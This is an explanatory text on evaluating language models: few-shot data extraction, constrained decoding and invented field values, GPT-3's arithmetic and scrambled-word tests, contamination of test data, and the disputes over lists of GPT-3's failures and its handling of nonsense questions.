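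## Extracting data and converting formats

Software often needs information in a fixed layout, such as a spreadsheet row or a database query. Several prompts in OpenAI's gallery turned ordinary text into layouts of this kind:

| Task | Input | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Table from prose | A paragraph about five invented fruits | One row per fruit, with its colour and flavour |
| Contact details | An email that mentions Kelly, Jane and Maya | The name and address of Maya, who sent it |
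| Airport codes | "I want to fly from Orlando to Boston" | MCO, BOS |
| Text to command | A request to ask a ski shop about a repair | A command that sends the shop a message |
| Text to SQL | A question about a company's departments | A query in SQL, the usual language for databases |
| Mood to colour | "a blue sky at dusk" | 3A5F9F, the code for a shade of blue |

All six outputs have the right layout, but their content comes from different sources. The fruits are invented, so every value in that table had to come from the paragraph. Neither airport code appears in the sentence, so the model had to supply them from its training, even though OpenAI described the task as extracting codes from text. The colour task has no single right answer, and any of about 16.8 million codes would fit the format.

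### Why examples suit these tasks

A layout is often easier to show than to describe. The command prompt has one worked example, which turns "Ask Constance if we need some bread" into this:

```
send-msg `find constance` Do we need some bread?
```

Instructions for the same task would have to cover the name of the command, the search for the recipient, the special quotation marks around it, and the change from an indirect question to a direct one. The example shows all of this in one line, and the model's message to the ski shop follows the same pattern.

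An example is less helpful when the new input differs from it. The prompt below, with invented data, turns notes about customers into rows with a name, company, date and order number.

```
Text: Maria Lopez of Brightwater Foods rang on 14 June 2021 about order 5512.
Row: Maria Lopez | Brightwater Foods | 2021-06-14 | 5512
Text: On 2 May 2021, Tom Hale of Corder Tools complained about order 5307.
Row: Tom Hale | Corder Tools | 2021-05-02 | 5307
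Text: The manager of Northgate Books rang on 03/04/2021 about a torn cover.
Row:
```

Suppose the model continues with "David Northgate | Northgate Books | 2021-03-04 | 5618". Its form is perfect, because a program can split the row into four fields and read the date and the number. The content needs a separate check, field by field:

| Field | Output | What the text supports | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
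| Name | David Northgate | No name | No |
| Company | Northgate Books | Northgate Books | Yes |
| Date | 2021-03-04 | 3 April or 4 March | Unclear |
| Order number | 5618 | No number | No |

Only one of the four fields is clearly right, but a database would accept the whole row. The two examples don't show how to leave a field blank, or whether the day or the month comes first in a date like 03/04. The user could make the order clear by adding an example with the date 25/06/2021, which is only valid with the day first.

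One of OpenAI's own samples is a well-formed SQL query with an error that readers could easily miss. The prompt lists three database tables, one of which records salary payments, and asks for the departments that employed more than 10 people in the last three months. The model's query selects departments with `COUNT(*) > 10`, which counts payments instead of people. If the company pays monthly, a department with four employees has 12 payments in three months, so the query wrongly includes it. Counting each employee once, with `COUNT(DISTINCT e.id)`, would fix this.

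### GPT-3 on tables

Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, tested text-davinci-002 on five jobs that companies do with tables. They wrote each table row out as text, such as "name: … price: …", and asked a question about it. The table compares some of their results with those of the best earlier systems, most of them trained for the particular task. Prompts for the first four rows of results included ten examples, and those for the last two included three.

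| Task and dataset | Measure | No examples | With examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? (Walmart-Amazon) | F1 | 60.6 | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| The same question (Amazon-Google) | F1 | 54.3 | 63.5 | 75.6 |
| Fill in a missing value (Restaurant) | Accuracy | 70.9 | 88.4 | 77.2 |
| Is this value an error? (Hospital) | F1 | 6.9 | 97.8 | 94.4 |
| Convert values to another format (Bing-QueryLogs) | Accuracy | 24.0 | 54.0 | 32.0 |
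| Match columns in two databases (Synthea) | F1 | 0.5 | 45.2 | 38.5 |

The prompt asked whether a value contained an error without saying what counts as one, and the examples probably supplied that information. Layout alone can't explain the jump from 6.9 to 97.8, since the model nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" as required. Examples helped much less on Amazon-Google, where the listings are full of product codes and abbreviations. For instance, the model failed to match two listings for the same version of the program pcAnywhere.

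These scores depended on carefully chosen examples. Narayan and colleagues spent up to an hour per task writing examples to correct the model's mistakes on a validation set containing 10% of the labelled data. By Perez and colleagues' definition, this is tuned few-shot learning. When Narayan and colleagues used random examples instead, F1 on three product-matching datasets fell by an average of 14.7 points. Asking whether two products were "equivalent" instead of "the same" changed F1 by an average of 9.4 points, lowering it on two datasets and raising it on the third.

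### GPT-3 on medical text

Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* They compared the original GPT-3 with three much smaller models, using the same 100 labelled examples for each. They fine-tuned the small models on these examples. For GPT-3, software picked the examples most similar to each test sentence and put up to ten of them in the prompt. The researchers chose the prompt's wording by cross-validation on the same 100 examples, so this was true few-shot learning.

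On five datasets for finding the names of diseases, chemicals or genes, GPT-3 averaged an F1 of 51.5, while the small models averaged 67.1 to 68.2. On three datasets about relations, such as whether two drugs interact, GPT-3 averaged 36.0 and the small models 39.9 to 47.4.

Many of GPT-3's errors came from sentences with nothing to extract. In one disease dataset, up to half the sentences mention no disease. Earlier tests, including one by Zhao and colleagues, had left out such sentences. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed them, GPT-3's F1 rose from 43.6 to 59.8, while the F1 of RoBERTa-large, a smaller model, rose only from 67.7 to 70.4.

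They then tested whether examples could teach GPT-3 when to give an empty answer. They added a second sentence without a disease to a prompt that already had one sentence with a disease and one without. The probability of an empty answer rose from 19.4% to 49.1% for new sentences that named no disease, but also from 15.8% to 40.9% for those that did. The extra example made empty answers more likely overall but hardly improved GPT-3's ability to distinguish when they were right. Adding an example with blank fields to the customer prompt above could likewise produce blanks in the wrong rows.

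*Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with text-davinci-002 on notes written by doctors. In 105 short extracts, the model found 87% of the medications with no example in the prompt and 90% with one. Precision, the share of its answers that were right, rose from 83% to 92%. A rule-based program found 73% of the medications with a precision of 67%. The example also made the model's output tidier, so the code for turning it into a list shrank from 32 lines to 8.

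Another of their experiments separates form from content. The model had to find the phrase that a pronoun referred to, such as "some tremors" for "these". The researchers tried prompts with one worked example, and in some of them they deliberately gave a wrong answer:

| Prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| One example with a wrong answer | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| One example with the right answer | 0.75 | 0.77 |

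Here recall is the share of the correct phrase's words that the model gave, and precision is the share of the model's words that belonged to that phrase. In this test, the wrong example helped as much as the right one because it also showed the model that it should quote a phrase from the note and add nothing else. The examples had no measurable effect on the content of the answers.

Examples can also show which labels are available. When Agrawal and colleagues asked whether each medication was active, discontinued or neither, the model rarely chose "neither" unless the example included it. Including all three labels in the example raised the F1 score, averaged over the labels, from 0.62 to 0.71. The score was still 0.66 when the labels were shuffled so that many were wrong.

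The model still tended to give an answer when there was none. When the prompt asked for discontinued medications "if any" and the patient hadn't stopped taking anything, the model often listed active ones. The researchers avoided this by asking for all medications along with their status.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues called the gap between the two studies surprising and did not determine its cause, but several differences probably contributed. Agrawal and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, and their medication extracts described many changes of treatment, so the correct answer was rarely "none". Their baselines were also easier to beat, since most were rule-based programs or models trained on other data, whereas the small models in the less favourable study had been trained on the same datasets used to test them.

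How well GPT-3 compared with other models also depended on the scoring. On summaries of clinical trials, a model fine-tuned on 4,800 examples beat GPT-3 at marking the exact words that described treatments, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.61. But when two of the researchers checked whether the models had correctly listed the treatments being compared in 20 summaries, GPT-3 got 17 right and the fine-tuned model got 7. GPT-3 could often identify the treatments without following the dataset's rules about which words to include.

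### How software guarantees the format

Worked examples make the right format more likely, but *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that they can't guarantee it. Developers now usually get a guarantee from constrained decoding. The user supplies a schema, which lists the fields, the type of each and sometimes its permitted values. The output is usually in JSON, a text format that labels each value with its field name. Software converts the schema into a grammar, and at every step it works out which tokens could come next without breaking that grammar. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

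new P(token) = P(token) ÷ total P of all permitted tokens

Suppose a field for readers' reactions to a post permits only "positive", "negative" and "mixed", but the prompt contains no replies to the post. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to a token that would begin "There are no replies", 0.05 to "mixed", 0.03 to "positive" and 0.01 to "negative". The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.09, so restricting the output to them raises "mixed" to 0.05 ÷ 0.09, or 56%. The software will probably record a mixed reaction, although the model gave a 90% probability to starting an answer that there were no replies.

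In 2022, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used a softer version of constrained decoding, raising the probability of tokens from the input sentence to stop GPT-3 inventing names. In January 2025, *JSONSchemaBench* called constrained decoding the dominant technology for structured output, but found gaps in all kinds of tools when it tested six on 10,000 real schemas.

Constrained decoding works well for small models and simple schemas. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 92.9% of their outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all did with constraints. The constraints fixed errors such as writing a number as text, but not failures to follow multi-step instructions. According to *STAGE* (2026), a constraint "cannot supply a value the model does not know".

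*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same limit in models that take customers' orders. With a schema enforced, every output from the small model Gemma-2-2B was valid, but only 2.0% had the right content. The much larger GPT-OSS 120B produced valid output with or without enforcement, and its content was right in 81.3% of cases with enforcement and 83.0% without.

The guarantee of valid output can fail when a schema is complicated. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extracted data from 35 PDF documents. When the schema was part of the prompt, 51% of the outputs were valid. With the companies' own constrained modes, this fell to 37%, partly because those modes reject some schemas outright. All three companies' constrained modes rejected a schema for CVs that had produced valid output 62% of the time as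 part of a prompt. Neither method produced any valid output for company accounts with 369 fields.

Researchers disagree about whether constraints also make the content worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that they do no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separated the effect of enforcing a grammar from that of asking for JSON, and found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points on three models. A developer would therefore have to test the particular model.

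### Forms with no room for "unknown"

The example of the post without replies comes from an experiment in *PhantomFill*. Usman (2026) showed posts to 13 models, with like and reply counts but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. The experiment varied the answer format while keeping the question and post the same. The table shows how often, in per cent, six of the models invented a reaction.

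| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. That fits GPT-5.5, which was almost always honest in prose and never honest when every field required a value. It fits most of the other models less well, since all nine openly available ones invented a reaction in at least 65% of their prose answers. Haiku invented none, but it refused to fill in the form and wrote prose instead, which a program expecting JSON would treat as a failure.

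In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about support calls that had no transcripts. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases, because that field had a fixed list of options. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quote was available, and for that reason it never invented one.

Adding an "insufficient evidence" option to every fixed list is an easy remedy that worked for GPT-5.5 but failed for five open models under constrained decoding. In 40 trials per model, none chose the option for the reaction itself, although the software permitted it.

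### Current accuracy

Newer models still produce output that is valid in form but wrong in content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 scored best overall. Its output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were correct, and 46.9% of its answers were entirely correct. These figures probably understate how often the output would be good enough to use, because the scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong if the answer key had "American") and the researchers turned off the models' written reasoning where they could.

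Agents that can write and run code do better on business documents. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, used 370 documents. GPT-5.5 scored an F1 of 93.6 as a coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to answer in a single pass, scored 87.9 on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9 on those over 50 pages. It mostly left out whole records instead of misreading them, so its output could look tidy but lack most of the data. A product from LlamaIndex, the company that made the benchmark, got the top score of 95.6.

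The answer keys for text-to-SQL are unreliable. Researchers usually score a query by running it and comparing the result with that of a reference query. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues had experts check two popular benchmarks and found faults in 52.8% of the items in one and 62.8% in the other. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten. Another query gives a location's latitude and longitude in the wrong order. Like the query in OpenAI's gallery, both are valid in form but wrong in content.

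Jin and colleagues then corrected a sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems on them. One system's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first. The rankings of the 16 systems before and after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32.

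## Arithmetic, scrambled words and invented words

A program can generate thousands of sums or scrambled words along with their correct answers, whereas the answer keys for text-to-SQL have to be written by people, who make mistakes. Brown and colleagues used such programs to test GPT-3 on tasks that were unlikely to be in its training data. A model may translate a sentence well because its training data included many similar translations. If it can unscramble words that were scrambled in an unusual way, it is more likely to have adapted to the task using the prompt.

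### Arithmetic

Each of the ten arithmetic tests had 2,000 random problems, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and only the exact answer counted. The table gives GPT-3's percentage accuracy on five of the tests.

| Problem | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
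| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Two operations on single digits | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

With 50 examples, GPT-3 got 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right and 94.2% of three-digit ones, but only 9–10% of five-digit additions and subtractions. The 13-billion-parameter version solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of every other kind of problem.

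The low score in the last row is for problems such as 9 × (7 + 5). Each step is easy, but the format required an immediate answer, so GPT-3 couldn't write down 12 before multiplying it by 9.

To find out whether GPT-3 had memorised its answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions in their test, with the operation written as a symbol or a word. They found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 additions right, so memorising those 17 could explain only about 1% of its correct answers. It also often made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

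The search is weaker evidence against memorization for two-digit addition, where GPT-3's score was perfect. There are a million possible three-digit additions but only 10,000 two-digit ones, and a large part of the web could easily contain most of the two-digit ones. The search also covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it would have missed sums set out in columns.

### Scrambled words

For the word tests, Brown and colleagues distorted 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters in five ways, and GPT-3 had to recover the original words. Accuracy is again in per cent.

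| Task | Sample item | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | `s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n` → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Solve an anagram that keeps the first two and last two letters | `opoepnnt` → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Move letters from the front back to the end, or the reverse | `lyinevitab` → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Solve an anagram that keeps only the first and last letters | `criroptuon` → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
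| Read a word backwards | `stcejbo` → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 could rarely do any of these tasks without a worked example. Brown and colleagues took its improvement with examples as a sign that it learned the tasks from the prompt. They couldn't confirm that the tasks were absent from its training data, and researchers still dispute whether examples teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it already learned in training.

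Most people would find reversed words easier to solve than anagrams, because they only have to read the letters from the other end instead of searching for a real word that fits. Yet GPT-3 failed at reversed words even with 100 examples.

### How tokens hide letters and digits

One likely reason is that GPT-3 receives tokens instead of letters. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers, each identifying a token in its vocabulary. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's. The model can learn this only indirectly, for example from text that spells words out.

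"Strawberry" written backwards is "yrrebwarts", which the tokenizer might split into "y", "rre", "bw" and "arts". To reverse the word, the model has to connect two sets of tokens that don't overlap.

Inserted symbols may have made the letters easier to detect, because a letter with a symbol on either side is probably a token of its own. That would help explain why the model did best on this task. Early users of the API also found that GPT-3 solved anagrams better when they put spaces between the letters.

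Numbers caused similar trouble because GPT-3's tokenizer could keep one five-digit number whole and split another into pieces. A digit's position in a token therefore didn't reliably show its position in the number. Users found that GPT-3 did arithmetic more accurately when they wrote large numbers with commas, which break them into groups of at most three digits.

Tokens don't explain every failure with letters. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, tested seven models on questions about the letters in 175,000 short strings. The best model, GPT-4o, counted a given letter correctly 89% of the time but found the position of the letter's last occurrence only 63% of the time. The number of tokens in a word made almost no difference to its counting, though it made more errors when the letter occurred many times. It was worse at finding a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token.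 Tokens therefore seem to obscure where a letter is more than how often it occurs.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small model whose input included the spelling of each token. Its letter counting improved by 14.8%, but when asked to reverse a word, it still wrote the word forwards, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". Access to the letters was not enough for reversal, so GPT-3's failure with reversed words may have had more than one cause.

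### Invented words

A model can use a new word in a sentence without knowing how the word is spelled, since it only has to repeat the word's tokens. Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could do this with invented words. Their prompt began with a definition of a "whatpu", a small furry animal from Tanzania, and a sentence they had written using the word. They then gave GPT-3 five more definitions, one after another, and kept its earlier answers in the prompt.

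Given the invented word "Burringo", defined as a car with very fast acceleration, GPT-3 wrote about one that "my father drives to work every day". Given "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is slightly awkward and adds an h to the word.

The researchers generated all five sentences in one sitting, without omitting any or retrying a prompt. They followed the same rule in the grammar test, and published the correction in which GPT-3 lost the word "cheap". These results therefore avoid the selection that makes most demos hard to interpret, but there are very few of them. A model that succeeded only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting five out of five (0.55⁵).

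The test was also easy to pass. The researchers judged the sentences themselves, without a fixed scoring rule, and found them correct or at least plausible. The sentence about the Burringo would suit any car, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3 used the part of the definition about acceleration.

### The search for contamination

Newly invented words were very unlikely to be in GPT-3's training data, but many other tests used published material. One used 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. GPT-3 got 65.2% of them right with examples in the prompt, while college applicants averaged 57%. If the questions and answers were online, GPT-3 could have memorised some of them.

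Brown and colleagues' faulty filter searched for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test and the training text. It deleted each run and a 200-character window around it, and threw out any document that this broke into more than ten pieces. The bug affected long documents such as books, and the researchers found it only when they analysed the overlaps later.

The table compares some of GPT-3's scores on full benchmarks with its scores on only the "clean" items, those with no overlap with the training data. Items in the scrambling tasks are short, so for most of these tasks a shared run of only two words counted as an overlap. The researchers also read some of the overlapping text to see whether it gave away any answers.

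| Benchmark | Items with an overlap | Score on all items | Score on clean items | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 29.5 | The passages, without the questions or answers |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 79.3 | Some web pages that the question writers had used |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 132 of the puzzles, in a different format |
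| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.0 | Substantial real contamination |
| Easier anagrams | 705 of 10,000 | 40.2 | 37.4 | Mostly trivial items, such as "kayak = kayak" |

A lower score after removing test items that overlap with the training data doesn't always mean that a model has memorised answers. The anagram score fell because the removed items were easy. The same may be true of PIQA, since a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, had a similar drop. Brown and colleagues couldn't prove this, so they marked GPT-3's PIQA result with an asterisk. They also marked its Winograd result because the training data contained many of the puzzles.

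Comparing the full test with its clean items can also make a difference look small. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 89.9 on the overlapping items and 79.3 on the clean ones, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap between the full set and the clean items is 3 points, because the overlapping items made up 29% of the test.

### Common and rare numbers

Training data can affect a score even if it contains none of the test items. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, investigated whether models do better at sums with numbers that are common in their training text. GPT-3's training data wasn't public, so they used three smaller models trained on a public dataset. They counted how often each number occurred in it and calculated a performance gap:

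gap = accuracy with the most common 10% of numbers − accuracy with the least common 10%

A model that has properly learned to multiply should be about as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones. GPT-J, the largest of the three models studied, has 6 billion parameters. With two worked examples in the prompt, it solved 35.9% of multiplications such as 23 × 18. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with the most common numbers than on those with the least common, so it solved at least 77.6% of the former and at most 22.4% of the latter. Its accuracy with 24 differed from its accuracy with 23 by more than 20 points. Even the "rare" numbers in the study generally occurred millions of times in the training text.

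The gap was smaller, at 16.8 points, where GPT-J was 88.2% accurate. It disappeared when GPT-J converted decades into years with 8 or more examples, but that task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number.

These results weaken Brown and colleagues' argument, which relied on finding only 17 of the test additions in the training data. GPT-3 may have seen very few of the complete problems and still have done better on those with numbers that were common in its training data. A search for matching runs of 13 words wouldn't detect the complete problems either, since a question like "What is 24 times 18?" is too short.

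Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that a number's frequency causes the gap. Round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common in text and easy to multiply by, so the difficulty of the problems could explain part of it. The results also don't show how large the gap was for GPT-3. The researchers recommend checking for such a gap before claiming that a model can reason, and add that even a gap of zero probably wouldn't prove that it can.

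### Newer models

Written reasoning now makes a bigger difference to arithmetic than worked examples made for GPT-3. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often models got the first 15 significant digits of an answer right, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Maximum | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 |
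| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximum | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |

Fifty worked examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition by 46 points. More reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication by almost 84.

The leading models of 2025 still had trouble adding long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually calculated the sum with a short program, and went wrong only when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

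Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

- **Misalignment:** the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few digits.
- **Close carry errors:** the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

For several models, close carry errors seem almost independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 close carries, so a model that gets 2% of them wrong would fail on about a quarter of such sums.

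Tokenization still affects arithmetic results. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token. GPT-5 was more accurate when the digits divided evenly into groups of three. But the models with a separate token for every digit tended to make more misalignment errors, so splitting numbers into single digits isn't a simple solution.

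Tasks that are easy for a person can also be hard for a model. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), models are better at finding the first digit of a product than the last. A person can tell that 347 × 268 ends in 6 just from 7 × 8 = 56, but finding the first digit takes more work. The survey also reports that models still can't count reliably, although stronger models have been released since most of the work it covers.

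### Keeping test items unseen

Generating test items at random is a simple way to make sure that a model hasn't seen them. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certain to be new. Brown and colleagues also generated their sums at random, but they planned to release them, so later models may have trained on them. Anyone who wants to repeat the test can generate new sums.

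Uzan and Pinter did something similar with letters. Their program inserts a word into a question and computes the answer, so it can produce many new questions. The words come from public text, however, and even a new 20-digit number consists of short groups of digits that a model has seen before. Random generation therefore rules out memorised answers to whole problems, but not the frequency effects that Razeghi and colleagues describe.

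Generating test questions with a program works only if the program can also calculate the answers, which rules out most summarising and translation. Other ways to keep test answers out of the training data are to use recent articles, as in Goyal and colleagues' summarising test, to write new problems by hand, as in HumanEval, or to keep the test labels private, as in RAFT. Researchers can also restrict the training data, for example by training a model only on text from before 1931. Recent articles and handwritten problems stop being safe once a later model trains on them, whereas a program can keep producing new sums.

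## Lists of failures and the problem of the wrong prompt

Keeping test items out of the training data prevents inflated scores, but a score can still be too low because a model may fail with one prompt and succeed with another. This problem became a public dispute in the summer of 2020, when critics responded to lists of things GPT-3 could do with lists of its failures.

### 157 runs on everyday situations

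Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and emeritus professor, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published one such list that August. Their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, showed six failures and argued that GPT-3 understood the world too poorly for anyone to trust its output. They released all 157 runs behind the article on a separate page, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020).

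OpenAI hadn't given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. Most of the prompts begin a story about everyday life and stop where a sensible continuation requires some common sense. Marcus and Davis marked each continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it clearly wasn't, and flawed if it was nearly right. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations.

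In one story, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, and you have a cold, so you can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, you are a defence lawyer due in court. Your suit trousers are badly stained, but your expensive French bathing suit is clean. In GPT-3's continuation, you wear the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff escorts you in without comment.

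Some of the successes are just as striking. In one long prompt, a hotel keeper gives directions to a bridge and mentions that anyone who reaches Gloucester, the town with a huge Masonic lodge, has gone too far. You set off, stop paying attention, and look up to see a granite building with a Masonic sign. GPT-3 wrote that you were in Gloucester and had gone too far, which required connecting the sign to the hotel keeper's remark much earlier in the text.

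A single success or failure can mislead. Three other versions of the juice story replace the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant. At the same settings, GPT-3 continued each one with the drinker in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. But a model that continues every version with an injury isn't distinguishing poison from juice, so the three successes are no better evidence of understanding than the grape juice failure.

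### Selecting failures

Marcus and Davis disclosed that they wrote their items to be hard, tried them first on the text adventure game AI Dungeon, and dropped every item that got a reasonable answer. They kept no record of the dropped items, and the list contains near-duplicates. They therefore called their own totals "essentially meaningless" and asked researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

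GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the published runs, but its success rate on all the items Marcus and Davis wrote also depends on how many AI Dungeon got right, and the record of those is missing. Suppose GPT-3 would have succeeded on everything the game got right. If the game had handled 20% of the items, GPT-3's success rate on the full set would have been 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 56%. If the game had handled 80%, which the published runs don't rule out either, the rate would have been 89%.

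The article involved a second round of selection, since it showed six failures and none of the 71 successes on the full list. All but nine of the 157 runs came in pairs, with the same prompt run at temperature zero and at a more random setting that Summers-Stay preferred. For at least two of the article's six failures, the full list includes a success at the other setting. In one, a dinner host has a table too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half at temperature zero, but take the table apart at the more random setting.

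Such differences were common. Among the first 67 prompts run at both settings, GPT-3 succeeded on 41 at temperature zero and 19 at the more random setting. It succeeded at only one of the two settings on 30 of the 67. In one prompt, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo when you were born. GPT-3 gave your birthplace as Barcelona at temperature zero and as Tokyo at the more random setting. Each prompt was sampled only once at the random setting, and some of the failures there were due to a later sentence that strayed after a sensible start. Even so, GPT-3's success rate on these 67 prompts could have been reported as 28% at the random setting, 61% at temperature zero, or 67% if a success at either setting counted.

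A list of failures can be as selective as the lists of successes from the same summer. A commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that users like to share good samples and that "critics like to share bad samples even more". The commenter also described how sampling settings can hide an ability. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. At temperature zero the software returns the wrong answer every time, so repeating the test a hundred times adds no information.

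### Nonsense questions

Gwern replied to critics like these that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If GPT-3 answers a range of new questions correctly, the knowledge must be in the model. If it fails, the cause could be a badly worded prompt, too few examples or unsuitable settings. Gwern thought the important question was whether any prompt works.

His main example was a set of questions from Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). Lacker found that GPT-3 did well on trivia and simple common sense, but also answered questions that had no sensible answer as if they had one. It answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

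Lacker had used the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested by default. It contains five ordinary questions, each with a confident answer, so nothing in it shows that GPT-3 could refuse a question. Lacker acknowledged this and linked to prompts that did better. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had added two examples of nonsense questions and an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. With that prompt, GPT-3 rejected questions it had answered for Lacker.

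Arram Sabeti, another early user, then tested a longer version of Cammarata's prompt at temperature zero, in a post called *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. A model that rejected questions at random would not produce these results, so GPT-3 could often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones, an ability that Lacker's prompt had failed to elicit.

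The new prompt caused new errors. Both of its example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, and GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti fixed this error by adding two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, and the total of 29 includes the corrected answer. Sabeti also rewrote the nonsense examples as sensible questions with similar wording. GPT-3 accepted only two of these eight questions, which are not included in the totals. It rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", apparently because an example had paired Hawaii with rainbows.

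Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. His prompt allowed three replies: an answer, "I don't know", and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd question with a clear answer (there are nine muses and eight planets). It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis published every question he ran with this prompt and judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

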